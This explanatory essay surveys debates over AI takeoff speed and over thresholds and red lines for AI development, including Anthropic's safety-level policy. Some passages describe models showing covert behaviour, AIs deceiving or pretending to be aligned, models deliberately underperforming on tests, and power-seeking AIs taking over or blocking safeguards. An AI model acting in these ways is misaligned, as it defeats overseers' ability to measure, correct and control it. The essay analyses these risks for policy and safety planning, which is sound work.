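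He had co-written a paper that reported some covert behaviour in current models, which supports his view that such tendencies can show early. But one of his co-authors disagreed with him about what would happen next, and expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising their situation and developers train against whatever they catch. The co-author thought this fall would look like progress.

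The critic who had asked about problem D also asked whether Barak believed AIs would ever be able to take over. The critic said it would be odd to argue about how well a football team's training matches the game if one side didn't think the game would take place. Barak first answered that "takeover" lumps together abilities, such as those in hacking and biological weapons, that will arrive at different times. When asked again, he gave a qualified yes. He said that if progress continues, AIs will at some point be deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure. He wasn't sure it would make sense to treat them as a single entity, but if they all suddenly turned malicious together, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction.

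Barak accepts that something like After will probably come, but he rejects the idea that misaligned AIs would give no sign of their misalignment until then. He doesn't expect safety by default either, and he wrote that humanity could have many shots at the problem and miss them all. Some commenters thought this was already happening, with developers patching each failure without fixing its cause.

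### What would change their minds

Barak called the binary view "anti-empirical" because it seemed to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss any good result as evidence from Before. He asked what evidence from current AIs would change their expectations. A commenter who shared their worries suggested a model that almost never fails at tasks within its abilities, so that it practically never deletes a codebase or lies in its written reasoning. The commenter also suggested that people fully understand the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by today's standards. The commenter would find either result encouraging, but it probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

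A low failure rate is also ambiguous, because a well-aligned AI and one that hides its misalignment well would both produce it. A more distinctive sign would be an AI seizing its developer's data centre, getting caught and being shut down before another AI succeeds. A forecaster behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, agreed with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for this to happen. If such cases were likely to happen repeatedly, the forecaster would expect people to have several chances to learn how to control AIs of that power.

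Barak would move towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view if AIs crossed some threshold and began to behave in a completely strategic way, or if a new method gave arbitrary levels of intelligence without more computing power. He thinks the only plausible route to a true singularity is for each model to train a more intelligent successor with a fixed fraction of the computation. If one model takes eight months, the next four, the one after that two, and so on, the endless series fits into sixteen months. In autumn 2025 he saw no sign of this, since he expected large gains to require new hardware and data centres, which take time to build.

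### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go much further than Barak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They reject fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as an incoherent idea. In the subtitle of another essay, they state that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

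Their main reason is that a technology passes through several stages on its way to changing the world. Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change what they do to suit the tool. Each stage has its own pace. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators slow it down.

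So a new model's quality alone neither refutes them nor proves them right. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and some people found it disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange and suggested that people won over this way might not have understood the thesis. They also described their own worldview as "almost tautological", which invites the complaint that Barak made about Yudkowsky and Soares. But rapid adoption could prove their forecast of decades wrong.

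Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, so that it can absorb and recover from harm caused by accidents, misuse or misalignment. In their view, existing institutions can keep AI under human control. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark could mostly adapt its current regulations if AI is a normal technology, but might need entirely new institutions if it isn't. A review in the law journal Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is no reason to oppose laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

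Gradualists who expect rapid change can't count on having decades to adjust. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AIs go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The essay compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. A regulator who needs five years to write a rule would have plenty of time if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but would miss the whole transition if Davidson's model is right. This is why Christiano wants people to prepare in advance, and why Barak, who opposes the near-total ban on AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, wants developers to have strong ways of measuring and monitoring risks by the time society depends on AI.

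Another strategy is to influence when AGI arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that AGI might be safest if it arrives soon, provided that the takeoff is then slow and continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor see little value in such a plan, since they think society sets the pace no matter when a given ability arrives.

Slow adoption protects well against AIs that can do harm only after hospitals, banks and power companies have adopted them. It protects much less against an AI that its developer uses internally, because no outside institution has to approve that use. Barak, who is otherwise optimistic, considers a future risky if one developer faces no competition and uses its AI only in-house, and in that future the public would see few of the early failures he is counting on.

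## The case for splitting the pairs into separate variables

The labels "fast" and "slow" takeoff cover at least four variables: smoothness, duration, start date, and concentration of power, which is how far one company or country gets ahead of the rest. Gradualists who disagree about how long the small steps will take, and who will take them, therefore can't express their disagreement with these two labels.

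Suppose a takeoff begins next year, has no jumps, ends eight months later and leaves one company far ahead. Someone who uses "slow" to mean "smooth" would call this a slow takeoff. A government minister who heard the word would probably expect something decades away that lasts for years and leaves no one far ahead.

### Why a smooth takeoff may come sooner

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed in 2014 by the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He classed minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow. A smooth takeoff lasting three years is therefore slow in Christiano's sense but moderate in Bostrom's.

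The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* attributes some of the confusion to coincidence. Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and long timelines, so the post's author long assumed that a slow takeoff was a late one. The author weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner than a sharp one, because people would use each generation of AI to help build the next. In a sharp takeoff, AI wouldn't contribute much to AI research until near the end.

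Some made-up numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose AGI is twenty years of research away at today's pace. In a sharp takeoff, AI gives no help until AGI exists, so AGI arrives in year 20. In a smooth takeoff, suppose AI tools double the pace of research every five years. By year *t*, researchers have done (5/ln 2)(2^(*t*/5) − 1) years' worth of research at today's pace, which reaches 20 when *t* is about 9.6. AGI therefore arrives about a decade earlier in the smooth takeoff, even though both cases require the same amount of research.

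*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* makes this argument and adds that useful early systems also attract money and talent. Commenters pointed out that the conclusion depends on what one holds fixed. One supposed that an AI halfway to AGI arrives on the same date in both cases. The sharp takeoff then jumps straight to AGI, while the smooth one still has half the distance to cover. The smooth takeoff can therefore finish later, even with help from early AIs. Another noted that extra investment makes no difference if researchers already have all the money they can use.

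Forecasters' beliefs about difficulty can also hide the effect of smooth progress on timelines. Someone who thinks every improvement is hard to make will expect a smooth, late takeoff, while someone who thinks explosive growth needs only a low level of ability will expect a sharp, early one. So people who expect smooth progress may have longer timelines on average, even though each of them should expect AGI sooner with smooth progress than without it. This may be why "slow" seemed like a natural word for a smooth takeoff for so long.

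### World output as a yardstick

Christiano also proposed a definition that people could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because any four-year interval that contained a one-year doubling would pass the test automatically.

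In the simplest case, AI output just adds to human output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output equals it at year 0 and triples every year. Total output therefore rises from 2 at year 0 to 4 a year later, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before year 0, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so total output grew 1.98-fold over those four years. That is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

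Now suppose human output grows by 3% a year and reaches 1 at year 0. Four years earlier, human output was 0.89 and total output was 0.90. Total output grew about 2.2-fold over those four years, which makes the takeoff slow. AI output is the same in both cases, but the label changes to slow once human output grows by more than about 0.4% a year.

| AI output each year | Growth in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling, with flat human output | The same, with human output growing 3% a year |
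|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 2.5 | 2.9-fold (slow) | 3.1-fold (slow) |
| Multiplies by 3 | 1.98-fold (fast) | 2.2-fold (slow) |
| Multiplies by 4 | 1.5-fold (fast) | 1.7-fold (fast) |

The definition separates the top row from the bottom one, and Christiano has said that in this simple model the question is roughly whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year. But reality may be close to the middle row. He also doubts that the two outputs simply add. If AI also makes human workers more productive, growth shows up earlier and the takeoff is more likely to count as slow. A critic thought this effect was small enough to ignore. Christiano expected that some ways of measuring output would give a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how AI research is valued relative to other mental work.

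In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) suggests measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Cotra supposes that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while little else changes, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own progress that much until it has also automated physical work such as making chips, so the change takes years.

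Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't worried about it think it would speed up science only modestly. They have short timelines to AGI and very long timelines to a transformed world, so asking them for an AGI date doesn't reveal the disagreement.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model replaced "fast" and "slow" with an estimate of the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It starts with the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations, and he guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need about 10,000 times less. Companies close that gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. As AI takes over some of the research, chips and algorithms improve faster. Three factors limit this acceleration: ideas get harder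 to find, researchers duplicate one another's work, and tasks that AI can't do delay the rest.

The Astral Codex Ten essay that compared Davidson's takeoff to Mount Everest quotes a calculation that shows why he expected research to speed up so much. A company with enough chips to train AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it as software researchers. If doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years by then, the copies could finish that work within about a month. The calculation assumes the copies can all work in parallel without waiting for experiments, training runs or new chip factories.

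These were Davidson's rough probabilities, assuming AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff lasts less than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All tasks, if AGI needs 100,000 times less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks longer in the middle column because AI will probably automate AI research before it automates most other work, so the measured period starts earlier. In the last column, the start date and duration are linked because AGI that is easier to build comes sooner and takes less time to reach from the 20% mark. Even assuming continuous progress throughout, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of under a year at about 15%.

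He also distinguished what AI can do from what it changes. If AGI is aligned, he expected people to take around ten years to deploy it across the economy, because of the usual delays, political opposition and caution. If it isn't aligned, its impact could grow faster than its abilities, because at some point the AIs would stop waiting for people to deploy them.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in about 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and that updating his model for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

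### What later models changed

Davidson used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, instead uses a model that extrapolates the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model also splits AI research into coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. After AI has automated both, progress can speed up by itself if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

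With the median settings of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, if only AI's research taste improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The project calls this model less "binary" than its earlier one, which gave more weight to very fast and very slow takeoffs. The new model includes growth in computing power, which can keep a takeoff going after gains from self-improvement fade. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three.

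More detail doesn't always make a forecast firmer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Its author complained that one parameter in the larger model, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Ron Bodkin published a variant of the AI Futures Model on LessWrong in November 2026. When he assumed that AI is slow to learn which results have real value outside the test, the arrival of AI that beats top experts at everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

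*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also splits the idea of an intelligence explosion, separating software improvements from hardware improvements. A company can use better software in its research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion through software alone, if one is possible, could therefore be very quick.

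Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, further splits software progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. With a fixed number of chips and researchers, progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Improving efficiency alone eventually leaves the AIs waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

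A software explosion can be sustained only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the amount of AI research labour and the ceiling that human-only tasks put on output. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. Both estimates are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency is therefore probably the first thing to measure when predicting whether an explosion will happen. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

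Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds the time each loop takes, from one AI to the better AI it helps build. In Barak's example of a singularity, each model takes half as long as the last, so the endless series fits into sixteen months. Ord shows that the singularity depends on these shrinking steps. If every step took at least a month, at most sixteen would fit in that time, and ability would still be finite at the end no matter how much each step added.

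Many economic models hide this because they assume that ability *A* grows at a rate of *kA*^*r*. If *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity in finite time, so in these models any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. But growth at a rate of *A* log *A* is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord finds that this intermediate kind of growth becomes the normal case once each loop takes some minimum time. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that a singularity was near. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their loops take.

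These refinements may affect the details of the plan more than the decision to prepare. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while fellow forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both agreed that even the lower probability warranted a serious plan.

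### A decisive lead without a jump

Treating concentration of power as a separate variable makes a bigger difference to strategy. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) questioned the common assumption that one project could get a decisive strategic advantage only through a sharp takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

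Kokotajlo's argument begins with military history. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them all. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a four-month lead should be. Technology companies often have leads of that size. The leader doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world, because it can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Leaks and spying depend on people, so Kokotajlo didn't expect them to speed up nearly as much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb.

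One objection is that the other projects could form a coalition. Kokotajlo replied that sharing AI research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition would also amount to one more project with a decisive advantage.

He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had also confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has a year's worth of secret ideas at today's pace and would need thirty years' worth to dominate. If everyone's research becomes thirty times faster, a one-year lead is enough. But the others can now rediscover the secret ideas in about twelve days, so the leader still has only a thirtieth of the lead it needs, and that fraction is the same at any speed.

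The leader can keep a one-year lead if secret work drives the acceleration, because its stock of secrets then grows too. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from public research, the effect is more like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a widely shared takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely. But he thought one company could probably still gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

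Smooth progress can still produce a single winner. Whether it does depends on how much of the progress happens in one place and how much of it others can copy. Hanson's advice about shared standards is aimed at the same factors. The kind of winner matters too. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo was thinking of a company that gains control of a government through AI-assisted lobbying.

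### The point of no return

Kokotajlo also objected to using world output as a warning sign. For planning purposes, he cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but possibly after different delays. Faster growth requires new products, factories and robots. A power-seeking AI may only have to stop its opponents from getting safeguards adopted. An AI that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could still afford it as an adviser.

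One of his examples is an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It gets past its opponents quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would be a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, although the growth comes too late to serve as a warning. Davidson allowed for something similar in his forecast, giving about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy.

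Kokotajlo's historical evidence was that European powers already ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while world growth only took off around 1850. A commenter replied that Britain's population grew 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. People watching Britain might therefore have noticed something unusual well before it showed up in world totals. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example and agreed that output in the leading countries, or the share prices of AI companies, would be a better warning sign than world output.

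He proposed describing a takeoff by the conditions people would face just before the point of no return. These include whether smaller failures have given them something to learn from, whether the AIs are varied or mostly copies of one model, how worried the public is, how many groups share the lead, and how much the world has already changed. A takeoff could easily be slow by some of these measures and fast by others, and each affects a different part of a plan.

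### Soon but smooth

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described timelines and takeoff speed as a two-by-two matrix. He wrote that many people at the company thought the safest quadrant was short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, though its authors don't fully accept it. They concede that a late, slow takeoff would be safer still, but the case they present is that a takeoff is more likely to be slow if it begins soon.

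The main reason to split the pairs is a possible "compute overhang", which is computing power that exists but that nobody has yet used to train the most capable AI. If companies stop training while chip factories keep running, someone can later make a sudden leap by using all the accumulated chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this in a model of AI restraint, in which a lab that pauses reaches every later level of ability with more computing power than it would have had without the pause. Bodkin's model assumes that computing power grows by 180% a year, so a lab would have almost eight times as much after a two-year pause.

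This premise is weaker than it looks. A long pause could reduce the demand for chips. One commenter thought chip production would be easier to restrict than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. A lab with more chips could also use more of them for safety research. The other reason for starting soon is that coordination may be easier now, while there are only a few leading labs, but that advantage could disappear whether or not anyone hurries.

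In the AI Futures Model's simulations, shorter timelines tend to come with faster takeoffs, which seems to contradict the strategy. But this correlation arises largely because easier progress causes both, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company deliberately sped up. Kokotajlo also wasn't sure the correlation was right, since chips could pile up during a long wait and make takeoff faster.

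A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter compared two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast, and acceleration by a company cuts the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 3% to 25%. This gain comes almost entirely from the increase from 5% to 50% in the second world, which is the claim in dispute.

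The argument is most useful as a comparison between the value of time now and the value of time later. Another commenter guessed that a six-month pause today would shorten the takeoff by about three months, because the accumulated improvements would make progress faster afterwards. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile if a month during the takeoff is worth less than two months now. A third commenter thought a month during the takeoff was worth ten months now for alignment research, because researchers could study much more powerful systems. The pause would then gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

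These sums depend on the later period being long enough and safe enough to use. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in ability. A longer takeoff adds to the first danger even if it makes the second easier to manage. Christiano, who popularised the term "slow takeoff", now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

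## The case for drawing lines anyway

A company may describe its newest model with a dozen graded measurements, but it still has to decide whether to release it. Starting or stopping a training run is a similar choice. People who defend lines on these grounds can accept everything the gradualists say about the facts. The same argument justifies a doctor's cutoff for high blood pressure, since the risk rises gradually but the doctor still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

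Lines also have practical advantages. A company can agree to one before it has a finished product and a launch date, when it has less reason to talk itself into an exception. Outsiders can check whether a developer stayed below a stated limit far more easily than whether it was careful enough. Voters and diplomats can also rally around a prohibition, while few people campaign for a small reduction in risk. Nick Bostrom's maxipok, the rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, similarly leaves out detail so that people can act on it.

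### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's pledge to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea in 2023, gave an early statement of it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, which a model crosses when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists be very unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers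 inside it), since anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse.

Karnofsky thought that people with very different timelines could accept this commitment. Someone who thinks the ability will arrive next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than paying for some tests.

The hard part of using a tripwire is testing whether a model has reached it. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can have novices do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers instead asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than the real task, so a model that fails is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous. Results can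 also mislead if researchers prompt the model badly or if it has memorised the answers. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests show that a model is near the tripwire.

A scale can also have more than one line. OpenAI's framework at the time graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. This resembles the compromise Altman and Royston mentioned for medical data, which uses four or five groups instead of two.

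Karnofsky thought if-then commitments work best for a few large disasters that somebody can prevent, and less well for harm that builds up over many small incidents. He also doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so he hoped that outside auditors and then regulators would take over. In the meantime, he suggested an escape clause that would free a company from its promise if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models.

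*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should honour the lines people would have drawn a few years ago. In 2020, for example, someone might have proposed a pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. It is easy in hindsight to choose lines that AI has already crossed, and the 2020 version might have been too crude to be useful. Still, the example is a reason to write lines down early, so that people can hold companies to them.

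### Red lines

Unlike a tripwire, which marks the point at which a developer should add safeguards, a red line forbids something outright. On 22 September 2025, as the United Nations General Assembly began its session, more than 200 prominent people called for international red lines on AI. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that they included 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies. Their statement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree on these limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

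The campaign doesn't endorse particular lines, but its examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. It argues that red lines are the least that rival states can agree on, since all of them want to avoid disasters that cross borders. It points out that countries negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that the later Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

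These precedents fit some of the proposed lines much better than others. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve gas. Whether a human makes the decision to launch nuclear weapons is also close to a yes-or-no question, though an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends would be a doubtful case. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep that decision. But "significantly improve themselves" is a matter of degree. AI systems already contribute to AI research, so negotiators would have to say how much is significant and how closely a human must be involved.

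The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk, including offensive hacking and loss of control, came up independently in all of its workshops. That is encouraging, but countries can agree on an area of risk without agreeing on a limit. Its account of progress since the launch lists meetings with diplomats from more than twenty countries and many statements of support, but no agreement on the lines themselves.

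### A noisy line

Even a line that everyone accepts is hard to apply when the measurement is uncertain. Suppose the danger threshold is 50 on some test with a standard error of 5, so about two thirds of a model's scores would fall within 5 points of its true ability. If a model scores 48 and nothing else is known about it (a "flat prior"), its true ability follows a bell curve centred on 48 with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is 0.4 standard deviations above the centre, and about 34% of the curve lies above it, so a developer that treats 48 as a pass is taking about a one in three chance that the model is over the line.

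The developer can reduce this risk by acting at a lower score. If the trigger is 42, a model that only just passes scores 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold, so the chance that it is actually over the threshold is about 5%. However, a larger number of harmless models will then reach the trigger.

| True ability | Chance of setting off a trigger at 50 | Chance of setting off a trigger at 42 |
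|---|---|---|
| 40 (below the threshold) | 2% | 34% |
| 45 (below the threshold) | 16% | 73% |
| 52 (above the threshold) | 66% | 98% |
| 55 (above the threshold) | 84% | 99.5% |

People who agree completely about the evidence may still want different triggers, because the best trigger also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If overlooking a dangerous model does harm *L* and unnecessary safeguards do harm *C*, the safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). A trigger of 42 is right if overlooking the danger is about 17 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a trigger of 50 is right if the two are equally harmful.

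Better tests would cause fewer false alarms at the same level of risk. Averaging four independent tests would halve the standard error to 2.5. The developer could then raise the trigger to 46 with the same 5% risk, and a model with a true ability of 45 would set it off 34% of the time instead of 73%. But averaging reduces only independent errors. If researchers prompt the model badly in all four tests, or the model deliberately underperforms in all of them, the average will be wrong too.

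### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. It tied models' abilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Higher levels required stricter safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. The policy also included a buffer meant to ensure that a model was at least a sixfold scale-up away from the next threshold.

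The buffer lasted a year. In an October 2024 statement still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins confidently. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In the example above, this would be like knowing the score but not the standard error. From then on, the company had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below a threshold.

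In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels." Gradualists make the same point, but Anthropic had built its policy on levels. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for then releasing a model under ASL-3 with no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

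That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. But its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4. Anthropic's fuller report noted that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some related tasks.

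So Anthropic switched the safeguards on as a precaution. It began using classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block a narrow class of weapons information. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because they are a very large file.

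This is how a buffer should work, and the burden was bearable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic by then, says he believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. He is less sure that this was worth the effort. Anthropic also loosened its ASL-3 security standard slightly just before having to meet it. Earlier in May, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, later complained that requirements had changed when they became inconvenient.

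### The end of the pause commitment

More than nine months after switching on the safeguards, Anthropic still couldn't say whether the risk had been high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. It had supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026.

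Anthropic's earlier policy had implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. Its main reason is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can do less safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

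Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also gave reasons that apply to lines in general. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger, but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. The noisy test shows why one number can't easily serve both purposes. A cautious company adds safeguards at a score of 42, when there is a 5% chance of danger. If sceptical governments will act only when they are 95% sure, they need a score of 58. If each new model scores four points higher than the last, reaching 58 takes four more models. A company that stopped at 42 would spend that time trying to persuade people with evidence that wasn't yet convincing, and Karnofsky feared that most of them would think it was crying wolf.

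The next level was also much harder to meet. People generally understood it to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

When crossing a line has such burdensome consequences, a company has a reason not to notice that it has crossed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this incentive among the justifications for the change, and Karnofsky felt that the old policy had put distorting pressure on risk assessments. Anthropic faced this danger two weeks before the rewrite, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that a crossing was getting harder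 to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

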